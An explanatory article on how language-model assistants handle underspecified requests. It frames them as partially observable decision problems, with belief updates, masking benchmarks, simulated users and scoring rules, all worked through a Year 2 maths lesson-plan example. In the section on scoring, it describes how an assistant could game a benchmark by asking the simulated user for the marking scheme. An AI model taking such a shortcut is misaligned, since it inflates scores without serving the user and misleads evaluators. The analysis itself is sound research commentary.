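# When the prompt hides part of a good answer: partially observable tasks for language-model assistants

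## What does it mean for a prompt to hide part of a good answer?

A user's request to a language-model assistant, called a prompt, usually contains only part of what the assistant needs to write a good letter, report, lesson plan or piece of code. The rest is in the user's head, in the conventions of a profession or in a file that nobody attached. A request is underspecified if it leaves out information that affects the quality of the result. One line of research treats this as a problem of partial observation, in which the assistant can see some of the situation and must find out or guess the rest.

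*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a teacher who wants help with "a plan for teaching Maths for Year 2", which in England means children aged six and seven. The prompt includes the national curriculum's expectations for Year 2, which are that children solve addition and subtraction problems with objects and pictures, use mental and written methods, and know number facts up to 20 well enough to work out related facts up to 100. It also includes the Year 1 curriculum and a note that most of the children in this class add and subtract confidently up to 10, some use number bonds (pairs of numbers that make a given total), and a few still struggle with the idea of "equal to".

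This prompt is detailed compared with most. A model could still write a sensible plan from it that the teacher might send back, because she needs three sections the prompt doesn't mention: step-by-step teaching, pop-up quizzes for practice during the lesson, and reasoning and problem-solving activities graded for pupils of different levels. The curriculum statements and the note on the class are explicit information, while the three sections are hidden information. The ideal output, the plan the teacher would accept as fully meeting her need, depends on both.

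Users have decent reasons for leaving things out. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, point out that a prompt describing every detail of a picture would have to be as large as the picture. A good prompt therefore leaves most things implicit, which causes problems only when an omitted detail matters. Users may also not know what the model lacks. A teacher who has written plans in the same format for ten years may not think of the format as information the model needs. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, use the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge to explain why a person can recognise a satisfactory result without being able to say what makes it satisfactory.

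### Ambiguous words, missing details and unknown facts

Gaps in a request come in different kinds, and they call for different remedies.

Some requests have several readings. "Who is the richest club in the championship?" can't be answered until we know which championship the speaker means, and perhaps what counts as rich. The teacher's request is less ambiguous, but "a plan" could still cover one lesson or a whole term. The clarifying questions that Huang, Chen and colleagues collected suggest that models interpreted it differently. A question from one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was about what the teacher would include "in Week 2", while one from the model that the researchers had trained was about adapting to pupils during "each class session".

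Other requests are clear but lack a detail needed to answer them. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives a school problem as an example: Janet had some eggs and ate one, so how many does she have now? The equation is *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁ with *x*₁ = 1, and nobody can compute *y* without the starting number *x*₀. The paper distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification by when each arises. Ambiguity arises while the model turns the words into a problem, because several problems fit the words. Underspecification, in the paper's narrower sense, arises afterwards, when the model has the right problem but too few facts to solve it. The missing quizzes are an example of underspecification, because rereading the teacher's prompt would not supply them.

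Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, sort missing details by what they concern, after studying 33 office tasks on which software agents failed or diverged:

- the goal ("Write the summary", but for whom, and how long?)
- a constraint ("Book a reasonable flight", on what budget?)
- an input ("Use the latest dataset", stored where?)
- the context ("Send the report to the team", by email or chat?)

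In these terms the teacher's omission mostly concerns the goal, because the prompt does not settle what the finished plan must contain.

The line between ambiguity and missing detail is less clear than the definitions suggest. Pu and colleagues separate the two, yet one of their examples of a missing constraint is "List top customers", where "top" might mean by revenue or by number of orders, which looks a lot like ambiguity. The taxonomy in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts both kinds as underspecified. This wider usage seems more practical for someone waiting for a lesson plan, since either kind of gap can produce the wrong plan.

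The distinction between ambiguity and missing facts may still affect whether a model notices a problem. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, argue that ambiguity is easier to spot because the competing readings are in the wording, whereas a missing fact leaves no trace and a model can silently fill in its own value. This is plausible, but Pu and colleagues report contrary evidence. When they replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made confident wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail sometimes made the gap easier to notice.

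Some details that a prompt leaves open are not gaps. Ram and colleagues, who reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems, distinguish three situations. The user may not care, as with the choice between plastic counters and wooden cubes, so any reasonable choice will do and a question would waste the user's time. The user may have a definite answer in mind but not have conveyed it, as with the quizzes. Or the user may form a view only after seeing some options. Our teacher might have no opinion on how hard the hardest activity should be until she reads two candidates, and if the assistant asks her before then, she may give an answshe later takes back.

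Finally, a fact can be missing from the assistant's knowledge of the world, with nothing wrong in the user's words. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, describe a robot arm instructed to move to a certain point. The instruction is complete, but the arm's controller adds the same error to every command, so the arm lands one unit to the side each time. Asking the user to rephrase would not help. The agent has to move the arm, measure where it ends up and correct for the difference. In the classroom example, the prompt records that most children are confident up to 10, and an assistant might want to know how they cope with 8 + 5. The teacher may not know either, but could find out with a five-minute test.

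An assistant can know where a gap lies without knowing where to find the answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, describe a manager whose software agents handle purchases. If the manager forgot to mention a specification, it might be in the records of earlier orders, or the manager might be the only one who can supply it. The teacher's preferred format might similarly be visible in last year's plans, if the assistant has access to them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues note that some gaps can't be closed with any available evidence.

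### The teacher's request as a POMDP

The standard mathematical model for acting on partial information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot sees only what is in front of it, so it must work out its position from what it has done and seen so far. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so earlier history doesn't help predict it once the present state is known.

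The model has a handful of parts, and each has a counterpart in the lesson plan.

| Part | What it is | In the teacher's case |
|---|---|---|
| States | The ways things might be | The different plans she might want, with or without quizzes, graded activities and so on |
| Actions | What the agent can do | Ask her something, look something up, show a draft, hand over the finished plan |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | If her wishes are settled, a question leaves them as they were |
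| Observations | Signals about the state, each with a probability that depends on the state and the action | The prompt, then her answers and her reactions to drafts |
| Reward | A number for each action in each state | High for a plan that meets her need, less something for each demand on her time |

Asking a question and doing the work are both actions in a POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP has no separate class of information-gathering actions, because in general every action both changes the situation and reveals something about it. For example, writing a draft makes progress on the job, and the teacher's complaint that it has no quizzes is also the most useful information the assistant has received.

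Researchers who apply the model to assistants define its parts in slightly different ways. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to question users before it starts a long piece of research. The state is the user's complete intent, which does not change during the conversation, and the actions are clarifying questions. *IntentRL* treats the user's replies as part of the transitions, while Kaelbling and colleagues' definitions would make them observations, but this is mostly a difference in labelling. Two other choices matter more. *IntentRL* rewards a question for the information it yields, which is not quite the same as rewarding a good final report. It also assumes that intent is fixed, which excludes users who have not made up their minds. A POMDP can represent such users by letting a question or a draft change the state, but then someone has to specify how people's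 wishes shift when they see options, which is much harder to write down.

### Updating a belief after an answer

Since the assistant cannot see the state, it works from a belief: a probability for each state it considers possible. After taking action *a* and receiving observation *o*, it replaces the old belief *b* with a new one, *b*′, by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

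The sum gives the probability of each state *s*′ after the action, using the transition probabilities *T*. The factor *O* is the probability of getting this observation if *s*′ is the true state. Dividing by the denominator, the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one. If the teacher's wishes don't change, the sum reduces to the old belief, so the update multiplies each state's old probability by the probability of the answer in that state, then rescales.

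Suppose the assistant considers just three plans. Plan A has teaching steps only, plan B adds quizzes, and plan C has steps, quizzes and graded activities. It starts out favouring the plain version. It asks how the teacher checks, during a lesson, that the children are following, and she answers that she uses quick quizzes. A teacher who wants B or C would probably give that answer. One who wants A might give it too, since some teachers run quizzes without writing them into a plan, but this is less likely. With made-up numbers:

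| Plan | Belief before | Probability of her answer | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: steps only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| B: steps and quizzes | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| C: steps, quizzes, graded activities | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.45, and dividing each by 0.45 gives the last column. The teacher's answer has made plan A unlikely, but the odds of B to C are still three to two because the answer is equally probable under both. If the assistant now wrote the most probable plan, it would leave out the graded activities, and there is a 36% chance that the teacher wanted them. This is why Kaelbling and colleagues have the agent keep the whole distribution and not just its best guess. The assistant would do better to ask whether all the pupils do the same tasks. If she says that she sets harder ones for some, and that answer has probability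 0.9 under C and 0.1 under both A and B, then the probability of C rises to 0.83.

Not observing a signal is also evidence. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot stands on one of four squares in a row, and the third square is the goal. At first it is equally likely to be on any of the other three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten, and does not see the goal. Its belief becomes 0.10 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. Similarly, if the teacher describes her usual plan at length and never mentions homework, the assistant should lower its probability that she wants a homework section.

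Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the states on the list. If the assistant never considered graded activities, plan C starts at zero, and no evidence can raise it. This matters for assistants because nobody can list every lesson plan a teacher might want, whereas a robot's floor plan has a finite number of squares. Kaelbling and colleagues name the need to enumerate states as a weakness of their methods. Language models avoid enumerating states by working in ordinary text, usually without an explicit table of probabilities. Fang and Ke suggest that a model's reasoning over the conversation so far can approximate the Bayesian update. This is a useful way to think about what a good assistant would do, but it is an interpretation that they did not measure directly.

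### Simulated users and reinforcement learning

To study how assistants handle incomplete prompts, researchers need to know what each prompt leaves out. They usually take a complete task description, remove parts of it and record what they removed, which is called masking. A second language model then plays the user, answering the assistant's questions from the complete description. M R and colleagues instruct their simulated user to answer only what the assistant asks, so the assistant gets no credit for a vague "anything else?". Pu and colleagues' simulated user answers questions about the removed parts and otherwise tells the assistant to use its best judgement.

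Simulated users are cheap, don't tire of questions, and let researchers check exactly which hidden details a conversation revealed. But they also make the results somewhat harder to interpret. Huang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a conversation might fail because of a bad question or an unhelpful reply from the simulator, so they use a fixed algorithm to supply the answers for their logic, maths and gene-regulation problems.

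In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to write out the right question in advance. In Huang, Chen and colleagues' set-up, a question earns one point if the simulated user has to draw on the hidden information to answer it, and nothing otherwise. Asking the teacher how she checks understanding during a lesson could earn the point, but asking which year group she teaches could not, because the answer is in the prompt.

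Learning this way takes far more attempts than any group of teachers would sit through, so M R and colleagues, among others, train models with simulated users. The model becomes good at questioning simulated users whose goals are exactly defined, and only tests with people can show how much of that skill carries over.

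## How can a prompt be modelled as a partial view of an ideal output?

The POMDP describes how an assistant's knowledge changes during a conversation. Huang and colleagues, from whom the Year 2 maths plan comes, also give a more compact description of what the assistant lacks at the start. They write *E* for the explicit information in the prompt, *I* for the hidden information and *f* for the language model, treated as a function that turns information into a piece of writing. The ideal output *y*\* is what the model would write with everything in front of it, and the first answer *ŷ* is what it writes from the prompt alone:

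$$y^* = f(E, I) \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = f(E)$$

The goal is to make the difference between the two as small as possible. The assistant doesn't have *I*, so it has to form an estimate, *Î*, by asking questions or by reasoning about what the user probably wants. The improved answer is then

$$\hat{y} = f(E, \hat{I})$$

If an assistant learns about the teacher's step-by-step teaching and quizzes but not the graded activities, its estimate will be mostly right and the plan it writes will be missing one section.

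In POMDP terms, *I* is the hidden state and *Î* takes the place of the belief. A single estimate loses the alternatives that a belief keeps. The loss is smaller in the experiments than the notation implies, because *Î* there is the transcript of up to five questions and answers, and a model reading it can see when an answer was vague.

### Hiding half of a professional's instructions

Huang and colleagues took their tasks from *DOLOMITES*, a collection for which Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) recruited 266 professionals from 25 fields. All had formal education in their field and at least three years' experience. Each described two writing tasks from their own work, as if teaching a novice, by filling in a form with fields for the objective, the procedure, the input sections (what someone would normally start from), the output sections (what the finished document must contain) and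 any further notes. Filtering left 519 task templates, such as drafting a legal opinion or writing a protocol for a toxicity test. A separate group of experts thought that about 76% of these tasks were likely to come up regularly in their fields.

Malaviya and colleagues designed the collection to test writing, so they gave each model the whole task description along with the input. GPT-4's answers then contained 95% of the required sections. Huang and colleagues made it a test of asking by showing the assistant only half of the form:

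$$E = \langle \text{objective, input} \rangle \qquad I = \langle \text{procedure, output specification} \rangle$$

With the legal opinion, for example, the assistant sees the request for an opinion, the facts of the case and the applicable law. It does not see that the document should have an introduction, a statement of the issues, a discussion of law and precedent, and a conclusion with advice.

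This rule is easy to apply to hundreds of templates, and it guarantees that every prompt lacks something. It is less clear whether the rule matches what users do. Huang and colleagues assume that a typical user would state the objective and the input, but they did not measure this. Plenty of people ask for two pages with bullet points and forget to attach the report. Because of the instruction to write for a novice, the hidden half also contains a good deal that any competent lawyer knows and that a capable model probably knows too.

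For the score, Huang and colleagues turn the output specification into a checklist of *m* items, *c*₁ to *c*ₘ. A separate language model acts as judge and gives each item 1 if the answer covers it satisfactorily and 0 if not. The score is the average:

$$\text{Score}(\hat{y}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{Match}(c_j, \hat{y})$$

If the maths plan has one checklist item per section, a plan without the graded activities scores two thirds. The formula does not include the ideal output *y*\*. Scoring with the checklist replaces writing the ideal plan and measuring the distance to it.

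The checklist penalises omissions but not additions, so a bloated plan with twelve sections gets full marks if it includes the three required sections. It also covers only the output specification, so a question about the procedure can uncover hidden information without directly affecting the score.

### Hiding the goal as well as the details

Under that masking rule, the assistant always knows the objective. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) present VagueBench, a benchmark in which the objective can also be missing. They divide a complete need into intents, the things the user wants done, and details, the constraints on how to do them. They started with over 100,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and kept the 4,930 that were complete enough to divide this way. These contain an average of 1.36 intents and 4.63 details each.

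Their running example is a request to summarise an article in five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications. The intent is to summarise, and the two details are the format and the focus. They remove information in two stages:

- The intent-vague version blurs the goal and keeps the details: "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications".
- The fully vague version loses the details too: "Help me work on this article".

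Across the benchmark, intent-vague queries still express 77.0% of the original intents and details, and fully vague queries 18.7%.

Deleting a word doesn't always delete the information, though. Someone who asks for five bullet points on the economic implications of an article almost certainly wants a summary, and an assistant would be right to write one without asking. Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 50 intent-vague queries, and the judges thought a question was warranted in 98% and 96% of cases. But the judges saw the complete query next to the vague one, which makes any gap look more serious than it might to someone who sees only the vague one. The fully vague queries are a more convincing test.

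VagueBench's score addresses the padding problem by combining recall, the share of the user's intents and details that the answer satisfies, with precision, which falls when the answer rests on unsupported assumptions. The combined score is F1, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Suppose the assistant responds to the fully vague request with a five-point summary focused on the article's political background. Two of its three assumptions are right and it meets two of the three requirements, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. If it covers both the economics and the politics, recall rises to 1 but precision only to 0.75, for an F1 of 0.86. The benchmark also includes the complete queries, which reveal whether an assistant asks questions even when it doesn't need to.

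### Giving details different weights

Both of these scores count every item equally, but a user may care much more about some details than others. M R and colleagues, who study requests for pictures, start from a long description of a photograph and have a language model split it into details. Each detail *i* gets a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for its importance, and a yes-or-no check *χ*ᵢ that a judge applies to the assistant's final text *y*. The check equals 1 if the text contains the detail and 0 otherwise. The user's utility is the weighted share of details present:

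$$U(y) = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i\,\chi_i(y)}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

Recovered utility is the same ratio taken over *H*, the set of details missing from the prompt:

$$u_{\text{rec}}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} w_i\,\chi_i(y)}{\sum_{i \in H} w_i}$$

One of their photographs shows a yellow road sign. The request mentions the sign, its pole and two birds, and leaves out eight details. Here are three of the eight with their actual weights, and an invented result after a short conversation:

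| Hidden detail | Weight | In the final description? |
|---|---|---|
| The sign shows a black horse and buggy | 0.9 | Yes |
| The sign is weathered | 0.6 | No |
| There is a tree in the scene | 0.5 | Yes |

If these were the only hidden details, recovered utility would be (0.9 + 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.70, or 0.67 with equal weights. Suppose the details in the request have a total weight of 6. Overall utility is then 7.4/8, or 0.93, but copying out the request would have earned 0.75. Copying would earn zero recovered utility, because that measure gives no credit for what the user had already supplied.

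The weights have little effect on the score. M R and colleagues found that weighted and unweighted scores correlated at 0.985 or higher, and they used the unweighted score as the reward in training. The weights have more effect on which details are hidden, because a program picks the details to hide one at a time, with probability proportional to weight. If these three were the only details, the horse and buggy would have a 45% chance of being hidden first and the tree a 25% chance.

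This is an odd model of a forgetful user. M R and colleagues write that "our omissions are not random" and that people often leave out what seems obvious. Someone who wanted this picture would surely mention the horse and buggy before the weathering. Hiding important details gives the assistant something worth finding, but they are probably not the details people leave out.

### Omissions as evidence

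Why details are missing matters because silence can be evidence, as with the homework that the teacher never mentioned. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, treat a prompt *c* as a random draw from a distribution π(*c* | θ), where θ is the task that the user has in mind. A teacher who wants a given plan might phrase her request in many ways, some more likely than others. By Bayes' rule, an assistant that receives the prompt should then believe

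$$P(\theta \mid c) \propto \pi(c \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Here *P*(θ) is how common the task is, and π(*c* | θ) is how likely someone with that task is to write this prompt, with its omissions.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 30% of teachers want graded activities and 30% want an outdoor lesson. Teachers regard graded activities as routine, so only 10% of those who want them say so, while 95% of those who want an outdoor lesson mention it. Nobody mentions either feature without wanting it. If a prompt mentions neither, the probability that the teacher wants graded activities falls from 30% to 28%, and the probability that they want an outdoor lesson falls from 30% to 2%. The assistant should not plan an outdoor lesson, but it may well want to ask about graded activities.

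The idea predates language-model assistants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied it to reward functions, the formulas designers use to tell a machine what to aim for. The paper argues that a machine should treat such a formula as an observation about what the designer wants, and interpret it in the context in which the designer wrote it. A designer who had only certain terrain in mind, for example, has expressed no view about other terrain. Similarly, a prompt gives little evidence of what the user wants on matters they never considered.

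Artificial masking removes most of this evidence. In Huang and colleagues' data, every prompt lacks the output specification whatever the specification contains, so its absence is equally probable under every possible *I* and the assistant can learn nothing from it. In M R and colleagues' data, omissions may even mislead the assistant, because important details are more likely to be missing than trivial ones. The vague queries in VagueBench began as full requests from people who knew they wanted five bullet points, but a person who really types "Help me work on this article" may not have decided on such details.

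Listeners consider who is speaking when they interpret what someone says or omits. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews an eye-tracking experiment by Grodner and Sedivy in which people heard instructions such as "pick up the tall cup". Listeners normally infer that there is also a short cup, but they held back from this inference if they did not believe that the speaker had chosen the adjective for a reason. In another experiment in the review, listeners learned how informative each speaker tended to be, and they attributed new instructions that lacked necessary information to whichever speaker had earlier left out a needed adjective.

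Language models can fill gaps from context too, but they vary in how much they adjust to the speaker. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested three models on a building task with incomplete instructions. The models chose the reading that made sense in context 89% to 98% of the time when the speaker left out what the context made clear. When the speaker meant her words literally, Gemini still chose that reading 70% of the time, GPT 79% and Claude 92%, even after feedback that it was probably wrong.

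Prompts also change over time. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 English ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. They recorded whether each prompt named the action it requested, as in "Translate the song", or only implied it, as in "Here's the song". The share that only implied the action rose by 14.9 percentage points. The 2025 sample has more prompts from later in a conversation, which can rely on earlier turns, but the difference is only 4.5 points, too small to explain most of the shift. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have come to expect the system to work out what they mean. If so, the same omission means something different in 2025 than it did in 2023, and an assistant that learned about users from old conversations will misread some new ones.

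Even an assistant that knew the distribution perfectly could not always produce the ideal output, because different tasks can produce the same prompt. Mguni and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. If true severity runs from 0 to 1, every value from 0.60 up to 0.70 leads to the same report, "7". A system's best estimate is then 0.65, which leaves an error with a variance of 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008. This error is tiny, but more training data or a larger model would not remove it. Mguni and colleagues prove more generally that some error is unavoidable if the tasks in a family differ in more ways than the prompt can convey. Similarly, two teachers might send identical prompts but want different plans. No single plan can be ideal for both, so the assistant needs more information, which it could get by asking a question.

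### Who decides what is ideal?

That argument depends on the ideal belonging to the user. Huang and colleagues define it through the assistant, as the output *y*\* = *f*(*E*, *I*) that the model writes when it has all the information. The ideal will therefore differ between two assistants helping the same teacher, and if a model is bad at writing quizzes, its "ideal" lesson plan will contain bad quizzes.

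A worse problem is that the formula, taken literally, can't define a good result. The stated objective is to adjust the model's parameters until *f*(*E*) is as close as possible to *f*(*E*, *I*). A model that ignores its input and always writes the same text achieves this perfectly, because the two outputs are then identical. The notation is also loose elsewhere, since the simulated user's replies are written as *f*(*E*, *I*) too, which leaves out the question. None of this affects the experiments, in which different models ask the questions, answer them and write the final output, and the checklist comes from a human professional.

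For a fixed model, comparing *f*(*E*) with *f*(*E*, *I*) shows how much the missing information lowers the quality of the output, separately from any lack of skill. If a model writes poor quizzes even when the teacher has described them in full, asking the teacher better questions won't help. But the comparison needs an outside standard of quality. Mguni and colleagues supply one by defining the user's ideal independently of the system, as a probability distribution over outputs, and measuring how far the system's distribution departs from it.

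Another difficulty is that there is no single ideal output, since many different lesson plans would satisfy the teacher. Malaviya and colleagues warn that comparing an answer with a single reference text penalises valid answers that differ from it. Education was among the fields with the lowest average ratings in their tests, and they suggest that tasks like lesson planning are hard to evaluate because they are subjective.

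In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) replace the single ideal with a set. Let 𝓗 be all the solutions that meet the requirements stated in the prompt, and 𝓗\* those that are acceptable. They call a request ambiguous if 𝓗 contains everything in 𝓗\* and other solutions too. Each answer from the user adds a requirement and shrinks 𝓗 towards 𝓗\*. Plans with plastic counters and plans with wooden cubes are both in 𝓗\*, so the assistant doesn't need to ask which to use. This definition also makes ambiguity a property of the request, not of the model. A model may be unsure how to answer a clear request because the problem is hard.

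A set of acceptable solutions can't show that the teacher would accept one plan but much prefer another. A probability distribution can express degrees of preference, but using one can penalise an assistant that no teacher would object to. Mguni and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows when the system gives low probability to outputs that the user's ideal makes likely. If two plans were equally good and the ideal gave each a probability of one half, an assistant that always produced the first would have an infinite loss. For judging a single piece of work, a set of acceptable outputs seems closer to what people mean, perhaps with a score for quality within it.

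The checklist and the yes-or-no checks already work somewhat like this, because many plans can meet the same criteria. So the objection to a single ideal applies more to the formula for *y*\* than to the scores.

### Asking for the marking scheme

A different objection to the scores is that an assistant can obtain the marking scheme by asking the simulated user for it. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, the output specification is part of what the assistant has to discover, and the simulated user answers from the same specification that the judge marks against. One generic question, such as "Which sections should the document have, and what belongs in each?", would work equally well for a lesson plan, a legal opinion and a toxicity protocol, because the specification is missing from every prompt.

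This is partly reasonable, because a teacher who wants quizzes will judge the plan by whether it has them, and asking what she wants is sensible. But finding out how the children cope with 8 + 5 could also make the plan much better, and the answer adds nothing to the score if the specification doesn't mention it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some sensible questions fall outside the hidden information and aren't properly evaluated, which is why they had people rate the questions separately.

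A simulated user with written instructions can also answer questions that might baffle a real user. For example, one question from the trained model begins "How can I structure lesson plans to build on existing knowledge", which is roughly what the teacher might have asked the assistant. The simulated user can answer it from the hidden procedure, but a teacher might reasonably feel that she was being asked to do the work herself.

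*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) makes a related argument, that tests of interviewing and medical consultation reward getting through every possible question, when part of the skill is making people willing to answer. Another shortcut would be to ask broad questions that draw out several details at once, so M R and colleagues checked 667 of their simulated user's answers to one trained assistant. Only 1% of the hidden details in those answers came out without the assistant asking about them in some way, but 31% of the answers revealed two or more hidden details.

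A score can also overstate how much the prompt hides. *PaperGym* (2026), which concerns research plans, checks for this by having a language model read the research question and the marking criteria, then label each criterion by whether it could be inferred from the question alone. Running the assistant without letting it ask questions gives similar information. Under this condition, M R and colleagues' untrained assistant recovered 14.8% of the hidden details, whereas GPT-4o in Huang and colleagues' experiments met between 40% and 46% of the checklist, depending on the domain. The difference isn't surprising, since it is much easier to guess that a legal opinion needs a conclusion than that the horse on a road sign is facing right.

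## How do unobservable reasoning tasks differ from partially observable writing tasks?

Huang and colleagues also distinguish their work from earlier research on assistants that ask questions by how much the prompt reveals. They describe that research as concerned with everyday conversation "within fully unobservable environments and reasoning tasks". Their own tasks are open-ended writing in a partially observable environment.

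They don't define "fully unobservable", and the phrase could describe both conversation and reasoning tasks or only conversation. The citations favour the second reading, since a 2024 paper by Maximillian Chen and colleagues follows "everyday conversation" and *COLLABLLM*, by Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), follows "reasoning tasks". But the preceding paragraph cites the same conversation paper as an example of clarifying ambiguous information in a body of text, and that task isn't fully unobservable if the assistant can read the text.

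The distinction matters because there is more research on reasoning with missing information than on writing with it. If reasoning tasks are a different kind of problem, that research is a poor guide to how an assistant will handle a writing task such as a lesson plan.

### What "fully unobservable" could mean

In decision theory, an unobservable process is a POMDP in which the agent never receives an observation. The agent has a belief about the starting state and knows how its actions tend to change that state, but it can't react to what happens, so its plan is a fixed sequence of actions. Such a plan can sometimes work. For example, a robot without sensors can drive east for long enough to be fairly sure that it has reached the east wall.

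Observations make planning much more complicated. Suppose an assistant has five turns, with ten possible actions at each turn and a yes-or-no signal after each action. Without the signals there are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible plans. With them, a plan needs an action for every history of signals, which comes to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices and 10³¹ possible plans. For *A* actions, *O* possible observations and *h* turns, the two counts are

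$$A^{h} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A^{(O^{h}-1)/(O-1)}$$

Evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is also easy, because the starting belief can be carried forward one action at a time. Finding the best sequence can still be hard, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of turns.

The nearest equivalent to an unobservable reasoning task is what *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls an open-loop environment, where the agent receives one initial observation and then carries out a predetermined sequence of actions. An assistant that asks questions and gets answers is not in this position, whether the subject is algebra or lesson planning. But a writing task can be open-loop too, if the experimenter forbids questions. Huang and colleagues' experiments include a similar condition, in which GPT-4o writes straight from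 the prompt without asking anything.

"Fully unobservable" could instead mean that the prompt contains no information about the hidden target, as in guessing games. In *Query Your Way Out* (2026), a model asks multiple-choice questions to identify a hidden concept, such as the title of a specialised Wikipedia article. At the start, any concept is a candidate. The task is still a POMDP, but its starting belief is very vague, and the model learns something about the target from the first answer. Writing requests can contain almost as little information, such as "Help me work on this article" from VagueBench.

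"Unobservable" best fits reasoning tasks if it means that nobody can report the answer, so the assistant must derive it. A user who asks for the solution to a hard maths problem usually doesn't have it. However, the word is odd for an answer that follows from what the assistant can already see. Given 17 × 23, an ideal reasoner would immediately assign probability 1 to 391. A language model may be unsure, but it needs only to calculate the answer, without observing anything more.

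For this reason Li, Jin and colleagues classify self-contained reasoning tasks as fully observable, including KOR-Bench, a test whose prompts give all the rules and the complete state of each problem. This label and Huang and colleagues' seemingly opposite one are compatible if the first describes the problem and the second describes the answer. Li, Jin and colleagues' usage seems better because it matches Kaelbling and colleagues' definitions, in which observability depends on what the agent can see of the state, not on how hard it must think afterwards.

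### Janet's eggs and the lesson plan

It is therefore fairer to compare an incomplete writing request with an incomplete maths problem than with a complete one. An example is asking how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, without giving the number she started with.

| | Janet's eggs | The Year 2 lesson plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant sees | *y* = *x*₀ − 1 | The objective, the curriculum and a note on the class |
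| What it lacks | The starting number, *x*₀ | The required sections and the teaching procedure |
| Who knows the rest | Janet, or whoever set the problem | Mostly the teacher, though she may have to find some of it out |
| Is one answer enough? | Yes | Only if the question is very broad |
| How to check the result | Compare it with the correct number | Judge it against a checklist |
| Value of partial information | None for the final number | Some, because each section improves the plan |

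The cases are very similar in the first three rows. Both are partially observable, because each prompt shows part of what matters and somebody else has most of the rest.

The differences start with how tightly the missing information fixes the result. Al Bateh and Saab (2026), in *MIRA-Math*, give an exact definition for maths problems. If *v* is what the solver sees and *h* is the missing fact, then

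$$|\{y : y \text{ is consistent with } v \text{ and } h\}| = 1 \qquad |\{y : y \text{ is consistent with } v\}| > 1$$

An unobservable reasoning task has exactly one correct answer once the missing fact is known, and more than one possible answer until then. In the lesson plan task, many plans would still be acceptable if the teacher answered every question fully.

This affects whether an assistant can tell that it has asked enough. *QuestBench* describes a reasoning problem as a set of variables, some rules that connect them, some known values and a target. It calls a set of variables sufficient if knowing their values would determine the target. For Janet's eggs, *x*₀ alone is sufficient, so once the assistant knows its value, it can prove that it doesn't need to ask anything else. It can't prove this for the lesson plan, because it might learn about the teaching steps, the quizzes and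 the graded activities and still not know about a fourth thing that the teacher wants. In an experiment, a finite checklist defines when the assistant has asked enough, but the assistant doesn't see the checklist.

Partial information can also earn partial credit on a writing task, but not on a reasoning task that needs every missing fact. Suppose a task lacks three facts and an assistant has an 80% chance of obtaining each, independently of the others. If the task is a sum that needs all three, the assistant will get it right about 51% of the time (0.8³), ignoring lucky guesses. If the task is a document with one checklist item for each fact, its expected score is 80%. M R and colleagues' utility score works like the checklist. The assistant is equally good at asking in both cases, so we can't conclude from a lower score on reasoning tasks that models are worse at finding missing information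 there.

Still, a partial answer to a reasoning task can be useful, such as telling Janet she has "one fewer than you started with." *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for this sort of reply. Silently inventing the missing fact scores 0, stating an assumption openly 25, declining to answer 50, giving a formula that contains the unknown 75, and asking for the missing fact 100.

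Declining to answer makes more sense for a maths problem with a missing premise than for a lesson plan request. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) uses school maths problems with missing premises and instructs the model to answer "insufficient information" if it can't solve one. A teacher who asked for a lesson plan and got that answer would understandably be annoyed, because even a plain plan would save her some work.

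### How well models reason with missing premises

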